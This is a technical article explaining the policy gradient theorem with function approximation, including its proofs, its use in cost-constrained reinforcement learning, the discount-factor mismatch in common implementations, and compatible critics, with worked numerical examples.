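# The policy gradient theorem with function approximation and its use in cost-constrained reinforcement learning

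## Background: decision problems with rewards and cost limits

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible over time. One family of techniques, policy gradient methods, expresses the program's behaviour as a formula with adjustable parameters, estimates how small changes to the parameters would affect long-run reward, and adjusts them to increase it. The policy gradient theorem expresses the rate of change of reward with respect to the parameters in a form that the program can estimate from its own experience. The standard reference is *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, by Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), which also established when a learned approximation can replace the true long-run values.

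Reward is often not the only thing that matters. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that could damage the plant or hurt people nearby while learning to assemble a new product. It is often easier to set a limit on such harm than to include it in the reward. The policy gradient theorem holds for any expected quantity that accumulates over time, so it gives the gradient of expected cost as well as expected reward. Several methods for maximising reward under a cost limit are based on it.

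### States, actions and long-run reward

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$. The agent (the learning program) takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s_t,a_t)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The first state comes from a fixed starting distribution $\mu$.

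A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. Such a policy is stationary, because the probabilities depend only on the current state and not on the history or the time step. It is deterministic if it assigns probability 1 to one action in every state, and stochastic otherwise. Policy gradient methods search a family of policies $\pi_\theta$, in which a parameter vector $\theta$ determines all the probabilities.

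The usual measure of a policy is its expected discounted reward:

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards and keeps the infinite sum finite. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Sutton and colleagues also treat the long-run average reward per step, which needs no discount, and their theorem covers both objectives.

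Three further functions describe how good a situation is under a given policy:

$$Q_R^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big],$$

$$V_R^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q_R^\pi(s,a),\qquad A_R^\pi(s,a)=Q_R^\pi(s,a)-V_R^\pi(s).$$

The action value $Q$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The state value $V$ is the average of $Q$ over actions drawn from the policy. The advantage $A$ is the difference $Q - V$, so in every state the advantages, weighted by the policy's probabilities, sum to zero.

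The last ingredient is the visitation distribution, which records how often a policy reaches each state, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho^\pi(s)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

Most papers write it $d^\pi$; the letter $\rho$ keeps it apart from the cost limit $d$. In this form, which Sutton and colleagues use, the weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Achiam and colleagues multiply them by $1-\gamma$ to obtain true probabilities, which is why factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appear in some papers' formulas and not in others'. With either convention the long-run reward becomes a sum over states, here

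$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_s\rho^\pi(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a).$$

The gradient of $J_R$ looks hard to compute from this identity. Changing $\theta$ changes the action probabilities, which are known, but it also changes $\rho^\pi$, which depends on transition probabilities that are usually unknown.

### Function approximation and greedy policies

In a small problem a program can keep a table with one entry for each state and action. When states are very numerous or continuous, it needs function approximation: a formula with far fewer parameters than there are states. In the linear version, which Kim and Laber (2026), in *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA*, set out, the designer picks features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_M$ of a state and action, and learning adjusts a weight on each:

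$$Q^\pi(s,a)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i(s,a)\,w_i.$$

A neural network also computes estimates from features, but it learns the features too. Whether the features are fixed or learned, states share parameters, so correcting the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others.

In the 1990s most researchers approximated only the value function. The policy was either greedy, always taking the action with the highest estimated value, or an "ε-greedy" variant that acts at random a small fraction ε of the time. Sutton and colleagues objected that this approach aims at deterministic policies, although the best policy is often stochastic, and that an arbitrarily small change in an action's estimated value can change whether the policy selects it.

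The first objection needs some care, because in an ordinary MDP whose states the agent can tell apart, some deterministic policy is always optimal. The work that Sutton and colleagues cite on this point, *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), concerns agents that observe the state only partially. Function approximation can create the same problem by giving different states the same features. In an example from Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook, reproduced in Kang's lecture slides, an agent must leave a corridor of three squares by the right-hand end and receives a reward of −1 for every step. The actions "left" and "right" have swapped effects in the middle square, and the features make all three squares look alike. If the agent chooses "right" with probability $x$ everywhere, its expected total reward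 from the start is $-(4-2x)/(x(1-x))$. An ε-greedy method with ε = 0.1 can reach only $x=0.95$ or $x=0.05$, which give about −44 and −82. The best choice is $x\approx0.59$, which gives about −11.6.

The second objection, about sudden switches, applies even when the agent observes the state perfectly. If two actions have estimated values of 1.000 and 0.999, a correction of 0.002 to either one can change its probability from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. Dimitri Bertsekas's survey *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the space of value parameters divides into regions, each with its own greedy policy, and that a learning process hovering near a boundary keeps crossing it. The parameters may even converge while the policy keeps switching, a behaviour known as chattering.

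*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) constructs small examples in which the damage is easy to follow. In one, a single choice leads either left, through states B and then D, or right, through C and then E. Going right is worth 2 in total and going left is worth 0. The approximator gives B and E one shared value, and C and D another. The algorithm fits these values to the states that the current policy visits, makes the policy greedy, and repeats. Suppose the true values of B, D, C and E are 0, 1, 2 and 3. While the policy goes left, the fit assigns 0 to B and 1 to D. C shares D's value of 1, so right looks better and the policy switches. Now the fit assigns 2 to C and 3 to E. B shares E's value of 3, so the policy switches back, and the cycle repeats forever.

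If the rewards make D worth −1 instead, the outcome is worse. B now looks better than C whichever way the policy goes, so the algorithm settles on going left, the inferior policy, from any starting point. Its value estimates are exactly right for every state this policy visits. The errors are in the estimates for states the policy avoids, which the greedy step relies on.

The greedy action also flips often in large networks. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured value-based agents on Atari games and found that the greedy action changed in roughly 10% of states after a single gradient update. More than 50 practitioners had been asked how many updates such a change would take, and their median guess was 1,000. The agents still played well, and the churn even helped by varying their experience, so that many needed no added random exploration. The discontinuity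 therefore need not prevent high reward, but it is a bigger problem under a cost limit, because any flip may make the policy exceed the limit.

Later theory has narrowed the objection for smoother policies. SARSA, which learns the values of the policy it is currently following, can chatter with an ε-greedy policy, as Kim and Laber recount, but it converges with linear features if the policy changes gradually enough as the estimates change. Q-learning estimates the values of the best policy directly, and many researchers had believed it liable to diverge with linear features. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves that its weights stay bounded in mean square if the agent explores with a suitable softmax policy, in which an action's probability rises smoothly with its estimated value. The weights approach a bounded set but need not settle at a point. In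 the experiments of *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2025), SARSA still chattered for a while before settling, even with a softmax policy, whereas a method with separate policy parameters did not chatter.

Sutton and colleagues dropped the greedy step and represented a stochastic policy directly, with its own parameters $\theta$, which they moved along the gradient of performance. With this approach, a small change in $\theta$ makes only a small change in the policy and in the states it visits, but the method can guarantee only a local optimum.

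### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$ to the MDP. The expected cumulative cost has the same form as the reward objective,

$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the problem is

$$\max_\pi\;J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

A policy is feasible if it satisfies the limit. The limit applies to an expectation, so a feasible policy can exceed $d$ on some runs if lower costs on other runs keep the average within the limit. Replacing $r$ with $c$ in the earlier definitions gives the cost versions $Q_C^\pi$, $V_C^\pi$ and $A_C^\pi$. The visitation distribution stays the same because it doesn't depend on rewards or costs. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit.

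The standard account of the theory is *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, by Altman (1999). For problems with finitely many states and actions, if any feasible policy exists, then some stationary policy is optimal, even among policies that depend on the entire history. Csaba Szepesvári gives a short proof in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). For any policy, let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. These counts determine both objectives, since $J_R=\sum x(s,a)r(s,a)$ and $J_C=\sum x(s,a)c(s,a)$. The stationary policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_b x(s,b)$ produces the same counts, so it has the same reward and cost as the original policy, even if that policy depends on history.

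The same counts turn the problem into a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation in which the objective and all constraints are linear:

$$\max_{x\ge0}\;\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,$$

$$\sum_a x(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{for every state }s'.$$

The last line requires visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. A solver finds the best $x$, and the ratio in Szepesvári's proof converts it into a policy. But the program needs the transition probabilities $P$ and one variable for every state-action pair. For a robot with continuous joint angles, $P$ is unknown and there are too many pairs to list, so researchers use policy gradients for such problems. They then search only within the family $\pi_\theta$, which may not contain the optimal policy.

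With cost limits, an optimal policy may need to be stochastic even when the agent sees every state perfectly, but it needs little randomness. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) that with $M$ constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. In a finite problem with a single cost limit, the agent needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. Requiring a deterministic policy can greatly reduce the reward and makes the computation harder. Szepesvári explains in his post that deciding whether any deterministic policy is feasible is NP-hard, at least as hard as deciding whether a graph has a closed route through every vertex exactly once. The linear program avoids this difficulty.

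The optimal policy also depends on where the process starts, unlike in an ordinary MDP. Szepesvári illustrates this with an example that has two states, left and right, and counts only the first step. Restated in terms of costs, moving from left to right gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, staying on the right gives a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, and staying on the left gives no reward and no cost. The cost limit is 0. If the process always starts on the left, the agent must stay there. If it starts on the left three-quarters of the time and on the right otherwise, the negative cost of staying on the right allows the agent to move right in a third of the starts on the left.

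### A two-action example

The smallest problem that shows the effect of a cost limit has one state and one decision, after which the episode ends. The action "fast" gives reward 1 and cost 1, "slow" gives 0 and 0, and the limit on expected cost is $d=0.3$. Let $p$ be the probability of fast, with a single parameter $\theta$:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}},\qquad J_R=p,\qquad J_C=p.$$

Discounting has no effect because nothing follows the first step. The action values are 1 for fast and 0 for slow, the state value is $p$, and the advantages are $1-p$ for fast and $-p$ for slow. The corresponding values for cost are the same.

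Reward rises with $p$ and the limit requires $p\le0.3$, so the optimum is $p=0.3$, at $\theta=\ln(0.3/0.7)\approx-0.85$. No deterministic policy can represent this optimum. "Always fast" has an expected cost of 1, more than three times the limit, and "always slow" meets the limit but earns no reward. A greedy policy would pick fast even with perfect knowledge of the reward values. The parameterised policy can set $p$ to any value between 0 and 1, and small changes in $\theta$ change $p$ only slightly. Raising $\theta$ by 0.1 from the optimum moves $p$ from 0.30 to about 0.32. Since the limit applies to the average cost, the optimal policy still incurs a cost of 1 on three runs in ten.

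In this example, the gradients of reward and cost with respect to $\theta$ are equal at every $p$. Following the reward gradient alone moves $p$ past 0.3 towards 1, and descending the cost gradient alone moves it towards 0. Constrained policy gradient methods differ in how they combine the two gradients.

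## The policy gradient theorem and its proof

In problems longer than the two-action example, the visitation distribution also changes with $\theta$. Write $\nabla$ for the derivative with respect to $\theta$. Applying the product rule to $J_R=\sum_s\rho^\pi(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)$ gives two sums:

$$\nabla J_R=\sum_s\rho^\pi(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)+\sum_s\nabla\rho^\pi(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a).$$

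The obstacle is $\nabla\rho^\pi$ in the second sum. Theorem 1 of Sutton and colleagues replaces both sums with one:

$$\nabla J_R=\sum_s\rho^\pi(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,Q_R^\pi(s,a).$$

This is the same as the first sum, except that the action value replaces the immediate reward. It contains no derivative of the visitation distribution, but $Q$ still accounts for the policy's effect on later states because it includes the rewards in all the states that an action leads to.

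The theorem holds for any MDP and any policy whose probabilities are differentiable in $\theta$. In symbols, the average-reward objective is

$$\bar J_R(\pi)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

In the average-reward version, $\rho^\pi$ becomes the stationary distribution $\bar\rho^\pi$, the long-run fraction of time that the agent spends in each state. Sutton and colleagues assume that this distribution exists and does not depend on the starting state. The action value becomes the total amount by which future rewards exceed the average:

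$$\bar Q_R^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(s_t,a_t)-\bar J_R(\pi)\,\big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\big].$$

### Proof for discounted reward

The proof starts from the state value, $V_R^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)Q_R^\pi(s,a)$. Differentiating it with the product rule gives

$$\nabla V_R^\pi(s)=\sum_a\big[\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,Q_R^\pi(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla Q_R^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

The Bellman equation splits an action value into the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state:

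$$Q_R^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_R^\pi(s').$$

Neither $r$ nor $P$ depends on $\theta$, so $\nabla Q_R^\pi(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\nabla V_R^\pi(s')$. Let $g(s)=\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)Q_R^\pi(s,a)$, and let $P_\pi(s'\mid s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)P(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the policy. Substituting then gives

$$\nabla V_R^\pi(s)=g(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s'\mid s)\,\nabla V_R^\pi(s').$$

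This is itself a Bellman equation, with $g$ in the role of the reward. The right-hand side contains $\nabla V$ at the next state, to which the same equation applies. Substituting repeatedly produces $g$ at the current state, plus $\gamma$ times its expected value one step later, plus $\gamma^2$ times its expected value two steps later, and so on:

$$\nabla V_R^\pi(s)=\sum_x\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\Pr(s\to x\text{ in }k\text{ steps})\,g(x).$$

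After $n$ substitutions the remaining term has a factor $\gamma^n$, so in a finite problem it shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The last step averages over starting states. Since $J_R=\sum_s\mu(s)V_R^\pi(s)$ and $\mu$ does not depend on $\theta$, the total weight on $g(x)$ is the discounted number of visits to $x$, which is $\rho^\pi(x)$. This proves the theorem, and the same steps apply to a cost.

In the two-action example, the theorem gives $p(1-p)\cdot1-p(1-p)\cdot0=p(1-p)$, the same result as differentiating $J_R=p$ directly. At the constrained optimum, $p=0.3$, the gradient is 0.21. Because the example has only one state, it cannot show what happens to $\nabla\rho^\pi$.

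A two-step problem from Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, can. In the first state the agent continues with probability $p_1$ and otherwise ends the episode. In the second it collects a reward of 1 with probability $p_2$ and otherwise gets nothing. Each probability has its own parameter, with $p_i=1/(1+e^{-\theta_i})$ and derivative $p_i'=p_i(1-p_i)$. The expected discounted reward is $\gamma p_1p_2$. The visitation weights are 1 for the first state and $\gamma p_1$ for the second. Continuing is worth $\gamma p_2$, and collecting is worth 1. The theorem therefore gives

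$$\frac{\partial J_R}{\partial\theta_1}=1\cdot p_1'\cdot\gamma p_2,\qquad\frac{\partial J_R}{\partial\theta_2}=\gamma p_1\cdot p_2'\cdot 1,$$

which are the derivatives of $\gamma p_1p_2$. In the product-rule calculation, the derivative with respect to $\theta_1$ comes entirely from the change in visits to the second state, because the first state pays no immediate reward. In the theorem, the same quantity appears as the value of continuing.

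### Proof for average reward

For average reward there is no discount to make the remaining term vanish, and the proof takes a different route. The Bellman equation is now

$$\bar Q_R^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)-\bar J_R+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bar V_R^\pi(s').$$

Differentiating $\bar V$ as before and moving $\nabla\bar J_R$ to the left gives an equation that holds in every state, with $\bar g(s)=\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\bar Q_R^\pi(s,a)$:

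$$\nabla\bar J_R=\bar g(s)+\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s'\mid s)\,\nabla\bar V_R^\pi(s')-\nabla\bar V_R^\pi(s).$$

We now multiply by $\bar\rho^\pi(s)$ and sum over states. The left side stays the same because the weights sum to 1. A further step leaves the stationary distribution unchanged, so $\sum_s\bar\rho^\pi(s)P_\pi(s'\mid s)=\bar\rho^\pi(s')$. The middle term therefore becomes $\sum_{s'}\bar\rho^\pi(s')\nabla\bar V_R^\pi(s')$, which cancels the last term. This leaves $\nabla\bar J_R=\sum_s\bar\rho^\pi(s)\bar g(s)$.

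### From the theorem to an algorithm

To estimate the gradient from experience, a program needs to write it as an average over the states and actions that it encounters. The states pose no difficulty, but the sum over actions contains $\nabla\pi(a\mid s)$ and not $\pi(a\mid s)$. The identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ supplies the missing probability:

$$\nabla J_R=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,Q_R^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

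The vector $\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$, called the score function, points in the direction in parameter space that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the theorem turns a question about how the whole system responds to a change into one about the correlation between the score and the action value. The transition probabilities no longer appear in the formula, although they still determine which states the agent encounters.

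The action values are still unknown. The simplest substitute is the return, the discounted reward that the agent actually received from step $t$ onwards:

$$G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,r(s_k,a_k).$$

Given $s_t$ and $a_t$, its expected value is $Q_R^\pi(s_t,a_t)$, so the estimate remains correct on average. The resulting algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1988 and 1992. The program runs the current policy for an episode, computes $G_t$ for each step, and changes the parameters by

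$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\,G_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. It then discards the data and runs the new policy. Sutton and colleagues write the score as $\nabla\pi/\pi$ and explain that the division corrects for oversampling. If the policy takes one action nine times as often as another, that action receives nine times as many updates, and dividing by its probability cancels the advantage.

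REINFORCE is correct on average, but its individual estimates vary widely, since a return depends on every random event in the rest of the episode. Sutton and colleagues observe that it learns much more slowly than methods that use value functions. Part of the remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(s)$ from the return. Any function of the state will do, because the probabilities in each state always sum to 1:

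$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,b(s)=b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla 1=0.$$

The baseline must not depend on the action, or $b$ could not come outside the sum.

The mean is unaffected but the variance is not, and the two-action example shows by how much. The score is $1-p$ for "fast" and $-p$ for "slow". With baseline $b$, the estimate is $(1-p)(1-b)$ after fast and $pb$ after slow. Its mean is $p(1-p)$ for any $b$, while its variance is

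$$p(1-p)\,(1-p-b)^2.$$

At $p=0.3$, the variance is 0.103 without a baseline and 0.034 with the state value, $b=p$, as baseline. Adding a fixed reward of 10 to both actions leaves the gradient at 0.21 but raises the variance without a baseline to about 24. With the state value as baseline, the variance stays at 0.034.

The usual baseline is the state value, and subtracting it turns $Q$ into the advantage $A$. Sutton and colleagues write that the baseline should "presumably" be the best available approximation of the state value, and their caution is justified. In the original example at $p=0.9$, using the state value as the baseline increases the variance from 0.0009 to 0.058, while $b=1-p$ reduces it to zero. The best baseline is usually unknown in advance, but a program can learn an estimate of the state value from the same data.

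### Who found it first

Several researchers had parts of the result before 2000. Sutton and colleagues attribute this form of the gradient, for average reward, to a 1998 technical report by Marbach and Tsitsiklis. That report built on a related expression in terms of state values, due to Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan (1995) and to Cao and Chen (1997). Williams's theory of REINFORCE can also be read as implying the formula. Sutton and colleagues added the version for discounted reward from a start state and gave simpler, more direct proofs.

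Sutton and colleagues present the conditions under which a learned critic can replace the true action values as their main new result. Konda and Tsitsiklis independently reached a very similar result, and Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan had already proved a similar one for a special case that uses tables instead of general function approximation. Later accounts often shorten this history. For example, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* credits Williams with the episodic case and Sutton and colleagues with the general discounted case, but omits the average-reward work.

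### The missing discount

In the discounted case, the theorem contains the discount twice. It appears inside $Q$, where it reduces the weight of later rewards, and again as the factor $\gamma^t$, which reduces the weight of states that the agent reaches late. Most implementations keep the first and omit the second. They use every recorded step equally, so their average update is

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,Q_R^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

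Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, pointed out that several popular algorithms claimed to be unbiased omit the factor $\gamma^t$. He traced a related error to the 2000 paper, which fits the critic to states sampled by following the policy but doesn't apply discounted weights to them. This procedure is correct only for average reward or for $\gamma=1$. The REINFORCE update in the 2000 paper also lacks the factor $\gamma^t$.

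Thomas left open whether $F$ might be the gradient of some other objective. Nota and Thomas proved that in general it is not, using the two-step problem above. Without the factor $\gamma^t$, the second state has weight $p_1$ instead of $\gamma p_1$, and the update becomes

$$F_1=\gamma\,p_1'\,p_2,\qquad F_2=p_1\,p_2'.$$

If $F_1$ and $F_2$ were the partial derivatives of a smooth function, differentiating $F_1$ by $\theta_2$ and $F_2$ by $\theta_1$ would give the same result. They give $\gamma p_1'p_2'$ and $p_1'p_2'$, which differ whenever $\gamma<1$. So no objective has $F$ as its gradient, even in a small region of parameter space.

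Not following a gradient does little harm by itself. In the example, both components of $F$ are positive, so the update still increases the reward. Nota and Thomas note that temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate values, also doesn't follow a gradient, yet it converges under standard conditions with linear features.

Their second example is more worrying. A single parameter sets the probability $p$ of action 1 in every state, and $\gamma=0$, so the discounted objective counts only the first reward. In the first state, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns −1. In the second state, action 1 earns −2 but leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 earns 2 but leads to −100. The expected discounted reward is $2p-1$ and the expected undiscounted total is $198p-99$, so action 1 is better by either measure. The first state contributes $2p(1-p)$ to the update. The second should contribute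 nothing, but without the factor $\gamma^t$ it contributes $-4p(1-p)$. The sum is negative whenever $0<p<1$, so the update drives the policy towards the worst possible result on both objectives. A discount of zero is extreme, but Nota and Thomas state that similar failures occur in long problems with discounts of 0.99 or higher.

They also reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library. All eight omitted the factor, and only one of the accompanying papers acknowledged it. A revision of October 2026 keeps the proof and the examples but limits the result to updates that are summed over an episode of the current policy and use exact action values. The result does not rule out that proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used of the eight, follows the gradient of the temporary objective it builds from each batch of data.

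Thomas suggested that these algorithms work so well because they are better understood as maximising average reward, which he proved for a restricted set of problems. *Optimizing Average Reward Using Discounted Rewards* supports a version of this idea, showing that a similar biased estimate of the average-reward gradient is the exact gradient of a related discounted problem. If a process starts from the policy's stationary distribution, discounting scales every state's weight by the same factor, so omitting $\gamma^t$ does not change the direction of the update. But that starting distribution changes whenever the policy does, and the update omits the effect of this change. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) identifies the same omission in the episodic case, where $F$ includes the policy's effect on the values of states but not its effect on their distribution.

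*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) expresses $F$ as the gradient of the undiscounted reward plus an error of at most a constant times $1-\gamma$. If the program raises $\gamma$ towards 1 while reducing its step size at a matching rate, the gradient of the undiscounted objective converges to zero, as in ordinary gradient ascent. This guarantee does not apply to programs that keep $\gamma$ fixed, as most do.

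Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) proposed an explanation and tested it experimentally in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They compared ordinary PPO with a version that restored $\gamma^t$, on 12 combinations of a simulated robot and a discount factor. Ordinary PPO did better on 8 of them, even when scored by discounted reward. They hypothesized that late steps, which the correct weighting nearly ignores, help the neural network learn useful features. To test this, they built a third version in which late steps could influence the shared layers of the network but not the policy's own output. It improved on the corrected version in all 8 cases and roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5 of them.

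They then reversed the sign of the reward late in each episode, once $\gamma^t$ had fallen below 0.05, so that late steps reinforced the wrong actions. With this change, ordinary PPO lost by a large margin on 10 of the 12. Omitting $\gamma^t$ seems to help when late states resemble early ones and to hurt when they do not.

Restoring the factor also has a drawback, because the agent then learns very little from late steps. At $\gamma=0.99$, a step 500 moves into an episode has a weight of less than 0.007. Thomas suggested instead ending each episode with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step and applying no discount, but this may also discard much of the data. Che, Vasan and Mahmood (2023), in *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods*, waste less data by weighting each state by the average of $\gamma^t$ over all the times at which the agent visits it. They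 train a small network to predict this average. If the agent also visits a state early, its late visits to that state keep a substantial weight. The resulting gradient estimate has the same mean as under plain $\gamma^t$ weighting and a lower variance. On standard control benchmarks, the corrected algorithms matched or outperformed the uncorrected ones.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the most complete theoretical reply in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*. They proved that the uncorrected update still converges to the optimal reward if the policy has separate parameters for every state and action and the process can start in any non-terminal state. This is compatible with the failure that Nota and Thomas constructed. With separate parameters, a wrong weight on a state changes only how fast the policy improves there, but when states share a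 parameter, the gradient from an overweighted state can outweigh the gradients from the others.

Wang and colleagues also worked out which update is faster in the long run when each state has a single best action. Let $w_\gamma(s)$ and $w(s)$ be the shares of visits to $s$ under the optimal policy, with and without discounting, and let $N$ be the number of non-terminal states. With equal step sizes, the ratio of the uncorrected update's remaining error to that of the correctly weighted one approaches

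$$\frac1N\sum_s\frac{w_\gamma(s)}{w(s)}.$$

A ratio below 1 means that the uncorrected update is faster, and their examples include cases on either side.

Their guarantee is weaker for policies with shared parameters, the kind that matter in large problems. They bound the difference between the two update directions by a constant times $1-\gamma$, but the constant can be large. In episodic problems, the bound on the total difference between the two sets of visit shares is $2(1-\gamma)$ times an upper limit on the expected episode length. That difference cannot exceed 2, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is informative only if the limit is below 100 steps. In their neural network experiments on three small control tasks, the corrected and uncorrected runs generally became more alike as $\gamma$ approached 1. At lower values of $\gamma$, the uncorrected runs sometimes learned faster.

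When $\gamma=1$, the problem disappears because $\gamma^t$ is always 1. Lee and Ryu (2025) say in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* that this is the usual setting in reinforcement learning for language models. But the proof for discounted reward no longer applies, because the remaining term may not shrink and the number of visits to a state may be infinite. Sutton and colleagues allowed $\gamma=1$ only for tasks that end.

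Lee and Ryu extended the theorem to tasks without a fixed end by separating recurrent states, to which the process is certain to return, from transient ones. If total reward is finite under every policy, the expected reward in a recurrent state must be zero, so only visits to transient states contribute to the expected total, and the expected number of these visits is finite. The theorem has the same form as before when each transient state is weighted by its expected number of visits.

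Their version requires a policy that gives every action a positive probability, as a softmax policy does. Without this condition, the value can be discontinuous in the policy. In one of their examples, an agent that always stays where it is earns 0. If it has any chance of leaving at each step, it eventually leaves and earns −1. A softmax policy can come arbitrarily close to always staying, but its expected reward remains −1.

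## Replacing the true action values with a learned critic

The policy gradient formula needs the action values of the current policy, and the returns that REINFORCE uses in their place are noisy. An actor-critic method trains a second function, the critic, to approximate the action values from experience, while the policy itself is the actor. Because the critic pools data from many visits, its estimates vary less than single returns. Its errors, however, can turn the gradient in the wrong direction. If $f_w(s,a)$ is a critic with parameters $w$, putting it in place of $Q_R^\pi$ makes the formula fall short of the true gradient by

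$$\sum_s\rho^\pi(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,\big[Q_R^\pi(s,a)-f_w(s,a)\big].$$

This expression is zero when the critic is exact, and also when an inexact critic's errors cancel in the sum. *Policy Evaluation and Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Markov Regime-Switching Systems* (2026) derives the continuous-time version of this result. Only the part of the error that correlates with the score function biases the gradient, and Theorem 2 of Sutton and colleagues gives two conditions under which that part is zero.

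### Theorem 2 and its proof

The first condition concerns the fit. A program can train the critic by following the policy and adjusting $w$ to reduce the squared difference between $f_w(s,a)$ and an unbiased estimate of the action value, such as the return. Once this process has settled at a local optimum, the derivative of the average squared error is zero:

$$\sum_s\rho^\pi(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\big[Q_R^\pi(s,a)-f_w(s,a)\big]\,\nabla_w f_w(s,a)=0.$$

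The second condition, compatibility, ties the form of the critic to the form of the policy. The critic's gradient in its own parameters must equal the policy's score function:

$$\nabla_w f_w(s,a)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

If both conditions hold, the critic can replace the true action values without changing the gradient:

$$\nabla J_R=\sum_s\rho^\pi(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,f_w(s,a).$$

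The proof takes two lines. Substituting the compatibility condition into the fit condition cancels the factor $\pi(a\mid s)$ and leaves

$$\sum_s\rho^\pi(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,\big[Q_R^\pi(s,a)-f_w(s,a)\big]=0.$$

This is exactly the shortfall above, so subtracting it from the policy gradient theorem replaces $Q_R^\pi$ with $f_w$.

The error of a least-squares fit is orthogonal to the features used in the fit. Under the compatibility condition, those features are the components of the score, and the gradient depends on the action values only through their correlation with the score. The critic can therefore be badly wrong about individual actions and still give the exact gradient.

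The orthogonality holds only under the weights used in the fit, which must be the policy's own discounted visitation distribution. The error that Thomas traced to the 2000 paper arises in this weighting. The proof does not depend on the signal being a reward, so the theorem also covers critics for costs.

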